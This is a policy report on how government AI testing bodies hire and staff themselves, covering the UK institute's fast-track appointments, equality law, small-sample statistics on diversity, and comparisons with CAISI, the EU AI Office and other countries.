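In the institute's field, candidates can expect to start work a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute raised the problem of hiring at that speed with the commission in 2024, and together they piloted the "Class Approvals" that Peter Wallich described. The commission approves a type of post in advance, on conditions that include technical and behavioural interviews and regular reports. It was satisfied enough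 with the pilot to expand it and offer the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people the institute appointed in this way, with notification dates from April to October 2025. All held 24-month temporary posts. They included the heads of testing and alignment, several engineers and the chief information security officer. Two had job titles in societal research, including Shahar Avin, who first came to the institute on secondment.

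The list covers only people paid at least a director's minimum salary, which Owen's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* puts at £97,000, so it is a poor guide to junior staff. It gives names but not sex, ethnicity or background, and guessing these from 15 names would be unreliable.

Hiring by exception may help or harm diversity. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page lists a more diverse workforce as a possible benefit, but the clearest examples are schemes for people such as veterans and care leavers. The institute hired its 15 recruits under a different exception, for temporary appointments, which lets a manager skip the public advertisement when a post is urgent or short-term. Without an advertisement, people who already know the team are more likely to hear about the job.

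In January 2024 the institute also advertised openly on WiredGov for research scientists, engineers and a chief information security officer, with applications through the government's jobs website. Some of the people it later hired by exception may have answered a public call like this, but the published list doesn't show how the institute found them. In its 2024 review, the commission recommended that departments be able to explain how they found the person in every case. Publishing how many hires came from public calls, referrals and direct approaches would reveal a lot about who gets a chance to compete.

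### When may an employer prefer one group?

An exception to open competition doesn't exempt the institute from discrimination law. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. They must consider these aims seriously when making decisions, but don't have to achieve any particular result. Before recruiting through staff contacts, for example, managers should ask who wouldn't hear about the job that way.

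Employers may also take "positive action" for a group that is under-represented or at a disadvantage. According to the official notes on the *Equality Act 2010*, this can include training aimed at that group, as long as it is a proportionate response to the problem. If few women applied for engineering posts, the institute could run a course on model testing for women, but it could not give them extra marks in the coding test.

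At the point of hiring, the *Equality Act 2010* allows a preference only as a tie-break, and only if four conditions hold:

- the group is under-represented or at a disadvantage
- the preferred candidate is as qualified as the other
- the employer has no policy of automatically favouring the group
- the preference is a proportionate response

"As qualified" covers everything the employer is looking for, including competence and past performance as well as degrees. In the official notes' example, a police service with few ethnic minority officers may choose a minority candidate from several equally qualified people if it has also considered the merits of the others. An employer that hires a woman over a better-qualified man because it employs few women has broken the law.

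Two finalists for an engineering post at the institute might score 82 and 80. If the two points reflect a real difference in ability, the panel must offer the job to the higher scorer. But if two markers often differ by five points on the same test, the panel could reasonably treat the finalists as equally good and use the tie-break. Such ties are probably rare when few people have the skills. If they occurred in three of 30 appointments, the tie-break could add at most three women.

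| Kind of diversity | What a British panel may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | Ask for a field or skill that the job needs | Add the requirement after seeing the applicants |
| Demographic | Advertise widely and break genuine ties | Appoint someone less qualified because of sex or ethnicity |
| Viewpoint | Test how well candidates challenge assumptions | Favour or reject people for their affiliations |

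### The American orders and the European panel

The United States has moved away from even these limited measures. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to close their diversity, equity and inclusion offices and end the programmes they ran (Executive Order 14151). The same day he called for a new merit-based hiring plan that would prevent agencies from choosing people by race, sex or religion (Executive Order 14170). The next day, a third order extended the campaign to federal contractors.

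The resulting Merit Hiring Plan appeared on 29 May 2025, according to *Hiring freeze extension FAQs* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* describes how the plan introduced hiring based on skills, changed the application process and aimed to fill posts faster. In October 2025 Trump issued another order with further instructions.

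Supporters of the orders think that any preference by race or sex is discrimination, even between equal candidates. This is a serious objection to the British tie-break, because a man can lose the job to a woman who is no better qualified, but a much weaker objection to collecting statistics on race and sex. The Merit Hiring Plan also told agencies to stop using such statistics in hiring, which makes it harder for managers to discover that a test or an interviewer is biased.

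Under Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission appoints a scientific panel of experts to advise on general-purpose AI models. The Commission must ensure "fair gender and geographical representation" on the panel, but the article sets no numerical standard for what is fair.

A balance rule works better for a panel than for employed staff. The Commission can choose a combination of members from a full list of candidates, whereas a British department usually fills posts one at a time and must take the best candidate each time. Panel members can also keep their main jobs, so many more people are willing to serve. The rule doesn't cover the engineers the EU employs to test models.

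### What can 30 hires reveal?

Critics often judge a hiring process by the team it produces, which is unreliable when the team is small. Suppose 20 per cent of the qualified candidates for a new testing body are women, and it hires 30 people without bias. On average it will hire six women, but by chance it will hire three or fewer about 12 per cent of the time, and nine or more about 13 per cent of the time.

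Now suppose the process is biased, so that a qualified woman is half as likely to be hired as an equally qualified man. The average number of women hired falls to just over three. But the body will still hire six or more women about 11 per cent of the time, and could then point to its team as evidence of fairness.

| Women among 30 hires | Unbiased process | Biased process |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 | 3.3 |
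| Chance of three or fewer | 12% | 57% |
| Chance of six or more | 57% | 11% |

A team with three women or fewer is therefore some evidence of bias, since this biased process produces one nearly five times as often as the fair one, but it is not enough to conclude that a particular testing body is biased. If every testing body hired 30 people and one in ten was biased in this way, about two-thirds of the bodies with three women or fewer would have hired fairly.

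Records from earlier stages of hiring are more useful because they cover more people. Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply, and 160 of the men and 25 of the women pass the first sift. The pass rates are 40 and 25 per cent, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in 100. The women might have had less relevant experience, but managers would know which stage to examine. The institute must have received enough applications by now to make this comparison.

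### Widening the pool

The 20 per cent in the example depends on how the body defines "qualified". Suppose 100 people meet the original job description, 20 of them women. If the body rewrites the description and finds 50 more people who can do the work, 25 of them women, then women make up 45 of the 150 candidates, or 30 per cent. An unbiased process will then hire nine women on average instead of six.

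The new description has not lowered the standard if all 150 can pass the same test of the work. The body may even hire better people because it is choosing 30 from a larger group, although it has to pay for more assessments. But if the extra 50 qualify only because the panel lowered the pass mark in coding, and the engineers will have to write code every day, the team will be weaker.

A requirement for two years at a leading AI company is easy to check and probably goes with useful experience. But someone who will build cyber ranges needs to be able to make a complicated network run reliably, and she might have learned that at a bank. The institute could drop the requirement for one round of hiring, give every applicant the same practical task and see how those from outside the companies perform. If almost none of them pass, the requirement was saving applicants and the institute time.

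Nationality and vetting rules are harder to drop. They exclude people who could do the work, but they exist for security reasons, so a better test of skill would not replace them.

### How many women and minority researchers are there?

Estimates of the share of women in AI depend heavily on who is counted. Interface, a European policy research organisation, estimated in *AI's Missing Link* (2024) that women made up about 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide, with a lower share in senior posts. An earlier count by WIRED and the company Element AI found that 12 per cent of the researchers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2017 were women.

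A team of 30 would have six or seven women on average at 22 per cent, and three or four at 12 per cent. A team with three women will therefore seem suspicious to a critic who uses the first figure and normal to a manager who uses the second. The conference figure is old, but the people who published there in 2017 are now about the right age to be research directors. Neither figure suits a job in experimental psychology, where most recent graduates are women.

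Data on ethnicity are patchier. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2021* found that among American residents who completed AI doctorates in 2019, 2.4 per cent were Black and 3.2 per cent Hispanic. A team of 30 hired without bias from this group would have no Black members almost half the time. British figures would differ because the population has a different ethnic makeup, and neither percentage includes foreign students, who receive many of the doctorates in the field.

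Neither Donelan's reply nor the commission's lists give the makeup of the institute's own staff. The institute is a directorate, so it doesn't have to publish workforce statistics separately from its department, and figures for the whole department show little about roughly 100 specialists. It could still publish its own figures, using broad groups and combining several years to protect individuals' privacy. Without those figures, no one can check whether the 2024 pledge is being met.

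### Which hiring methods are fair and also work?

A testing body should prefer selection methods that predict who will do the job well. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed decades of evidence on how closely candidates' results on each method matched their later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Structured interviews, which ask everyone the same planned questions and mark the answers by set rules, scored 0.42. Work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, scored 0.33, and unstructured interviews scored 0.19.

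Few of the people in those studies were AI researchers, so the exact numbers may not hold for them. Still, the studies support the institute's use of technical interviews and coding tests over an informal chat with a director. They also suggest that panels can address Wallich's complaint that they overlook specialists by keeping the fixed questions but having a specialist write them and mark the answers.

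Referrals are quick, and a former colleague knows things an interview won't reveal, such as whether someone finishes projects. But people tend to recommend others like themselves. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2018) describes a recruitment drive in Malawi that tested this. Men who were free to recommend anyone recommended few women, although men who were asked to recommend a woman could find qualified ones. London's AI researchers may behave differently, but Hogarth's first recruits were urging their own contacts to join, which created the same risk.

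Open advertising reaches people outside these circles, and the law normally requires it. But an advertisement does little good if it appears only where AI safety researchers will see it or closes after a few days. A testing body can also invite referrals and then give every candidate the same test.

### Do diverse teams test better?

The best evidence from AI testing concerns offensive and demeaning language. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had people attack a language model and then judge whether its replies broke rules against hate speech and stereotypes. Judges who belonged to the group a reply targeted were more likely than others to find that it broke the rules. A team with no disabled members might therefore miss some insults to disabled people, much as Wallach and colleagues warned.

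A judge who finds more violations isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no outside standard for what counts as demeaning. The result also has limited relevance to the UK institute, which no longer focuses on bias. Whether a model breaks into a simulated network doesn't depend on who is watching. The network designer's sex or ethnicity might affect which attacks she thought of, but *STAR* did not test that.

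For studies of persuasion or fraud, having varied volunteers probably matters more than having varied staff. Hackenburg and colleagues could compare 49 subgroups because they recruited thousands of people.

General management research gives less support to strong claims on either side. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 615 reports and found that demographic diversity, job-related diversity (which includes differences in training) and diversity of thinking were all associated with slightly better performance. Every average correlation was below 0.1, so each type of diversity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in performance between teams.

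Defenders of diverse hiring can reply that most of those teams were not looking for faults that others had missed, the task where a different background seems most likely to help. Sceptics can reply that this is a guess. They can add that variety in training is more obviously useful to a testing body, since a biologist knows things about viruses that an engineer does not, while a second engineer of a different sex may know much the same as the first.

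A testing body that can't find enough evaluators has reason to hire fairly even if a mixed team performs no better than a uniform one of equal skill. It loses good candidates when its advertisements don't reach them or its interviews underrate them.

A testing body could also study whether mixed backgrounds help a team find more faults. It could give the same model to 20 small teams matched for technical skill, half with members from mixed backgrounds and half with members from similar ones. It could then count the distinct faults each team finds, including only those an independent checker confirms. It should count security faults and social harms separately, because a mix of backgrounds may help teams find one kind but make no difference to the other.

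## How have other governments staffed their testing bodies?

The UK institute is part of a ministry and pays its technical staff a special allowance. Other governments have put their testers in a standards agency, a regulator, a university or a group of existing laboratories. The choice of host largely determines who may apply, what they earn and who can overrule them.

The bodies below do different jobs, so the table does not rank them. The European Union's AI Office enforces a law, for example, while the American CAISI tests models that companies submit voluntarily. A blank cell means no separate, comparable official figure appears to be public. None of the five seems to publish a separate count of its technical staff.

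| Body | Legal home | Budget | Total staff | Main hiring route | Place of social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISI | Standards agency NIST | $10m a year, 2024–2026, plus a $10m loan over 2025–26 | | Direct hire for limited terms | One of six teams studies AI in use (September 2026) |
| European Union: AI Office | European Commission | | Over 125 (2025) | Officials and contract staff | Economists on staff, some outside contracts |
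| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | S$50m for the host centre (2022) | | University employment | |
| France: INESIA | Four existing public bodies | | | Staff stay with their own employers | |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry | C$50m over five years (2024) | | Small office, funded researchers | Depends on the projects funded |

### The United States: a unit inside a standards agency

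The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards. NIST was a sensible place for a testing body because it is not mainly a regulator, so companies have less to fear from showing it a model, and because its scientists already know how to check whether a measurement is sound.

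Cooper (2024), in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, lists the institute's first leadership team. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, though some NIST staff reportedly opposed his appointment. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, joined as senior adviser. This put a social scientist in a senior role, although one adviser cannot run many studies.

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump returned to office in 2025. That February, NIST was also preparing to dismiss probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits with weak job protection. The institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old, but the number it lost is not public.

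In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre expanded, notes that he also shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks and recommended that NIST remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks. By the end of September 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which adopted the president's preferred term for AI.

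NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* requires the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The last duty can conflict with testing, because a report of a serious flaw in an American model could help a foreign government justify the regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist.

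### How CAISI hires

In December 2025 NIST advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. The upper figure is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington and about the same as the £145,000 the UK institute pays at its highest level. IFP says that to compete with companies, CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than this, which NIST can do under special authorities for scientific and other hard-to-fill posts.

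CAISI has one advantage over its British counterpart, an office in downtown San Francisco, where engineers at local companies can join the government without moving. But CAISI requires American citizenship, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, so it cannot hire an Indian researcher with permanent residence in California, who could work for OpenAI. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts.

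The centre can hire faster than most of the federal government. When NIST advertised for a research scientist to study AI in real workplaces, it used "direct-hire authority", which is available for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Managers still advertise the post and check that applicants meet the minimum requirements, but they don't have to score and rank them or give military veterans their usual preference. This saves time but removes a check on managers who prefer people they already know.

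The terms are less attractive than the speed. The researcher may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her "advances the public interest". In an ordinary probation, she would keep the job unless a manager decided to dismiss her. After the threatened dismissals of 2025, a candidate with a secure company job would be right to ask how often NIST certifies people to stay.

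NIST can extend a successful appointee's term to four years without another competition. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short terms suit people who want a few years of public service, but the centre has to replace them just as they have learned how its tests work.

CAISI can also borrow staff. NIST's December 2025 call for experts, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, offered guest research posts and work through non-profits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets agencies take people on loan from universities. IFP considers such loans useful stopgaps, but says they could not staff even a minimal version of the centre.

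IFP also wants Congress to create a foundation that could accept money from industry and philanthropists for fellowships at NIST. That might increase the supply of recruits, but if Anthropic or OpenAI paid for the fellows, they would be funding the people who test their models. The foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by refusing money from developers whose models CAISI examines.

### Social science under another name

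CAISI's Applied Systems team does work that sociotechnical critics might ask for. It observes how people use AI in real workflows, runs uplift studies of productivity and checks benchmarks for construct validity. NIST's history in measurement probably helps, since a standards agency readily accepts that a test can measure the wrong thing.

The team wanted its new researcher to draw on "methodologies from a range of fields", but applicants also needed an advanced technical understanding of generative AI and a record of peer-reviewed research. A degree could not substitute for this experience. A survey methodologist who had never worked on machine learning would not have qualified.

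NIST also advertised for a "social scientist" to manage CAISI's partnerships with leading AI companies. Applicants needed a degree in social science or equivalent knowledge, but the required experience was in running programmes, negotiating agreements and overseeing legal documents. The title seems to come from the federal job classification. Counting job titles could therefore give a misleading measure of disciplinary diversity, because the count would include this manager but miss any psychologist whom NIST had classified as a computer specialist.

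### What $10 million pays for

Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

Comparisons of CAISI's funding with Britain's differ depending on whether they count the loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) counted only the $10 million and put CAISI's funding at one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* included the loan and found that the UK institute had almost six times as much funding as CAISI.

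IFP's cost estimates give a rough idea of how many staff this money can support. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and NIST's running costs. It adds 10 per cent to the staff bill for other overheads, then 18 per cent to that total for outside contracts and computing. On these assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $10 million for 22. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which also suggests that CAISI has a team of around 30, if the comparison is between technical staff.

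The loan covered spending only until 30 September 2026. When NIST updated its careers page that day, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. The end of the loan is a likely reason, although the centre also lacked a permanent director to decide what posts it needed.

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, enough for about 59 people on the same assumptions. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, though this is a rough figure because it assumes the same salary for administrators and senior researchers.

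NIST could also move money from elsewhere. Its main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP says managers have considerable freedom over roughly 70 per cent of it. The extra $16 million in the White House request would take about 2 per cent of that flexible money. Other NIST laboratories would lose that money, but because NIST could move it, CAISI's small size is partly a choice by the leaders of NIST and the Commerce Department.

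### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House learned he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department thanked Burns and gave a less specific explanation, that it had decided on a different person.

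That person was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while still running NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

If the Washington Post's account is right, Burns lost the job because of his experience at Anthropic, which had also qualified him for it. Britain asked Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving to manage the conflicts of interest that came with their company experience. Former Anthropic researchers considering CAISI now have to wonder whether the White House will object to them too, although Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in July.

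CAISI's staff also lost much of their public audience in June, when, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), written that month, Senator Budd's office praised the centre's earlier public work on security flaws in Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in those models.

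The halt may have been partial. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. But in November the Associated Press still described publication as stopped. A halt makes recruitment harder, because the Applied Systems advertisement had promised its researcher the chance to publish and publicise her findings.

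By the autumn the White House was bringing the centre under closer supervision. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, so the details are uncertain.

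The move has some merit. In July Transformer found that CAISI had tested Anthropic's restricted models but had little influence on the administration's decision to impose export controls on them. Officials nearer the president might have more influence, and perhaps more money, but they might also find it harder to report something the president does not want to hear. Publishing the results would give them some protection against that, but CAISI has largely lost that protection.

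### The European Union: a tester that can issue fines

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The office helps enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model for evaluation, a power neither the British nor the American body has.

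The office employs both permanent officials and contract staff. Officials normally enter through EU-wide competitions, which are slow because the Commission uses them to fill many kinds of post. Contract staff can start sooner, and the office's first public call, in March 2024, sought technology specialists as contract staff. They joined in function group IV, the highest contract category, which covers grades 13 to 18. Contract staff in the Commission's own departments can usually stay for no more than six years.

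Pay depends on grade and experience, so a manager has little room to offer more to an exceptional engineer. But the offer is better than it looks from the gross salary, because staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move from another country usually receive an allowance worth 16 per cent of their pay. The package may attract a researcher from a university in Lisbon, but it won't match the shares an American company can offer.

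Contract staff must normally be citizens of an EU member state, with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. An Irish engineer who speaks only English would therefore not normally qualify. Since Brexit, the nationality rule has also excluded most British researchers, many of whom belong to Europe's largest group of AI safety specialists.

In 2024 the European Commission expected its AI Office to have more than 140 staff, and in 2025 it reported over 125. These totals include lawyers, economists and people who fund AI research or promote its use, so they don't show how many people can test a frontier model. The rules on pay and nationality would make technical posts hard to fill, but the office has not published vacancy figures that would confirm this.

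In 2025 the Commission tried to buy some of the expertise instead, seeking contractors for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. Most of the work concerned specific dangers, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but one part dealt with sociotechnical risks. Few firms can do this work, and some also test models for the companies that make them, so the Commission has to check who their other clients are.

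The AI Act's scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members, is another source of outside expertise. Members can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint some of them to carry out an evaluation. But a professor who serves on the panel alongside her main job can't stop teaching for a month when a company releases a new model.

It is hard to say whether the office had enough people when its powers to fine began. The Act makes developers test their own most capable models and document the results, so the office doesn't need to repeat every test, but it does need engineers who can spot a weak one. A developer facing a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would pay specialists to attack the Commission's evidence, and officials would have to defend it in court even if a contractor had run the test. A staff of 125, most of whom probably do other work, is not enough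 evidence that the office could do this against several companies at once.

### Using people who already have jobs

Some smaller governments have avoided building a large new team. Singapore, for example, designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute in 2024. The university already employed researchers, could recruit foreigners and did not have to pay them on civil service grades. It also has departments of psychology and public policy, although the institute does not have to use them.

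A university host gives scientists some distance from ministers, but academics need publications, and rerunning last year's test on a new model seldom produces a good one. Secret material about weapons is also harder to handle on a campus. South Korea instead put its testing body in a state-funded electronics research institute, which keeps much of the freedom in hiring and ties the work more closely to government. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also gives such a body a basis in law, which CAISI still lacks.

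France set up its national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in January 2025 as a federation of four existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity. The four are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer the group.

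INESIA had experienced staff on its first day because they already worked for its members. But it has little freedom to raise their pay, since each member keeps its own pay rules. If a new model needs urgent testing, someone has to persuade four managers to release people from other work. The members cover security, computing and measurement well, but none of them works mainly on social science, so none is likely to provide that expertise unless the two steering bodies ask for it.

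Canada launched its institute in November 2024 and promised C$50 million over five years. A small office in the industry ministry coordinates the work, the research organisation CIFAR funds academics, and the National Research Council runs projects for the government. India has also planned a central hub linked to universities and other research institutions.

A network offers the widest choice of disciplines, because the government can fund an anthropologist for one project without finding her a permanent post. It suits research that takes a year or two, but is much less suited to confidential testing before a release, since a company will hesitate to give an unreleased model to several universities, each of which would need its own security arrangements. Canada's central office could test such models itself, but it would then need its own engineers and face the same competition for them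 as everyone else.

### Design, money or politics?

Doubling each body's budget would probably remove some of these differences but not others. CAISI's small team would probably grow, and it could run a wider range of tests. The citizenship rule and the EU's language requirement would remain. More money would help INESIA hire, but its members would still have to agree on who did the work.

Politics explains much of what happened to CAISI in 2026. In 2024, NIST also had no legal power over companies and no statute protected CAISI, yet the centre had a permanent director and published its work. But its legal form made the later changes easy, because Lutnick could rename it and redirect its work without a vote in Congress, and the White House could halt its reports. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but a future president could still block its reports unless the law also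 protected its right to publish.

The UK institute is little better protected. It also depends on ministers and cannot force a developer to provide a model, and Peter Kyle dropped bias from its work without a vote in Parliament. It has had more money and, for most of its existence, prime ministers who took more interest in it. The AI Office is more secure because an EU law gives the Commission duties that one commissioner cannot cancel, but it also has rigid grades and nationality rules that make engineers hard to hire.

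A testing body's institutional design affects the role of social science less than it affects other parts of staffing. A standards agency employs people to check whether benchmarks are valid, a regulator pays for outside advice on sociotechnical risks, and a British ministry runs persuasion trials with thousands of volunteers. Each could have done the others' work with the staff and money. Their research depends more on which risks ministers asked about and whether anyone senior thought to ask how people would use the model.
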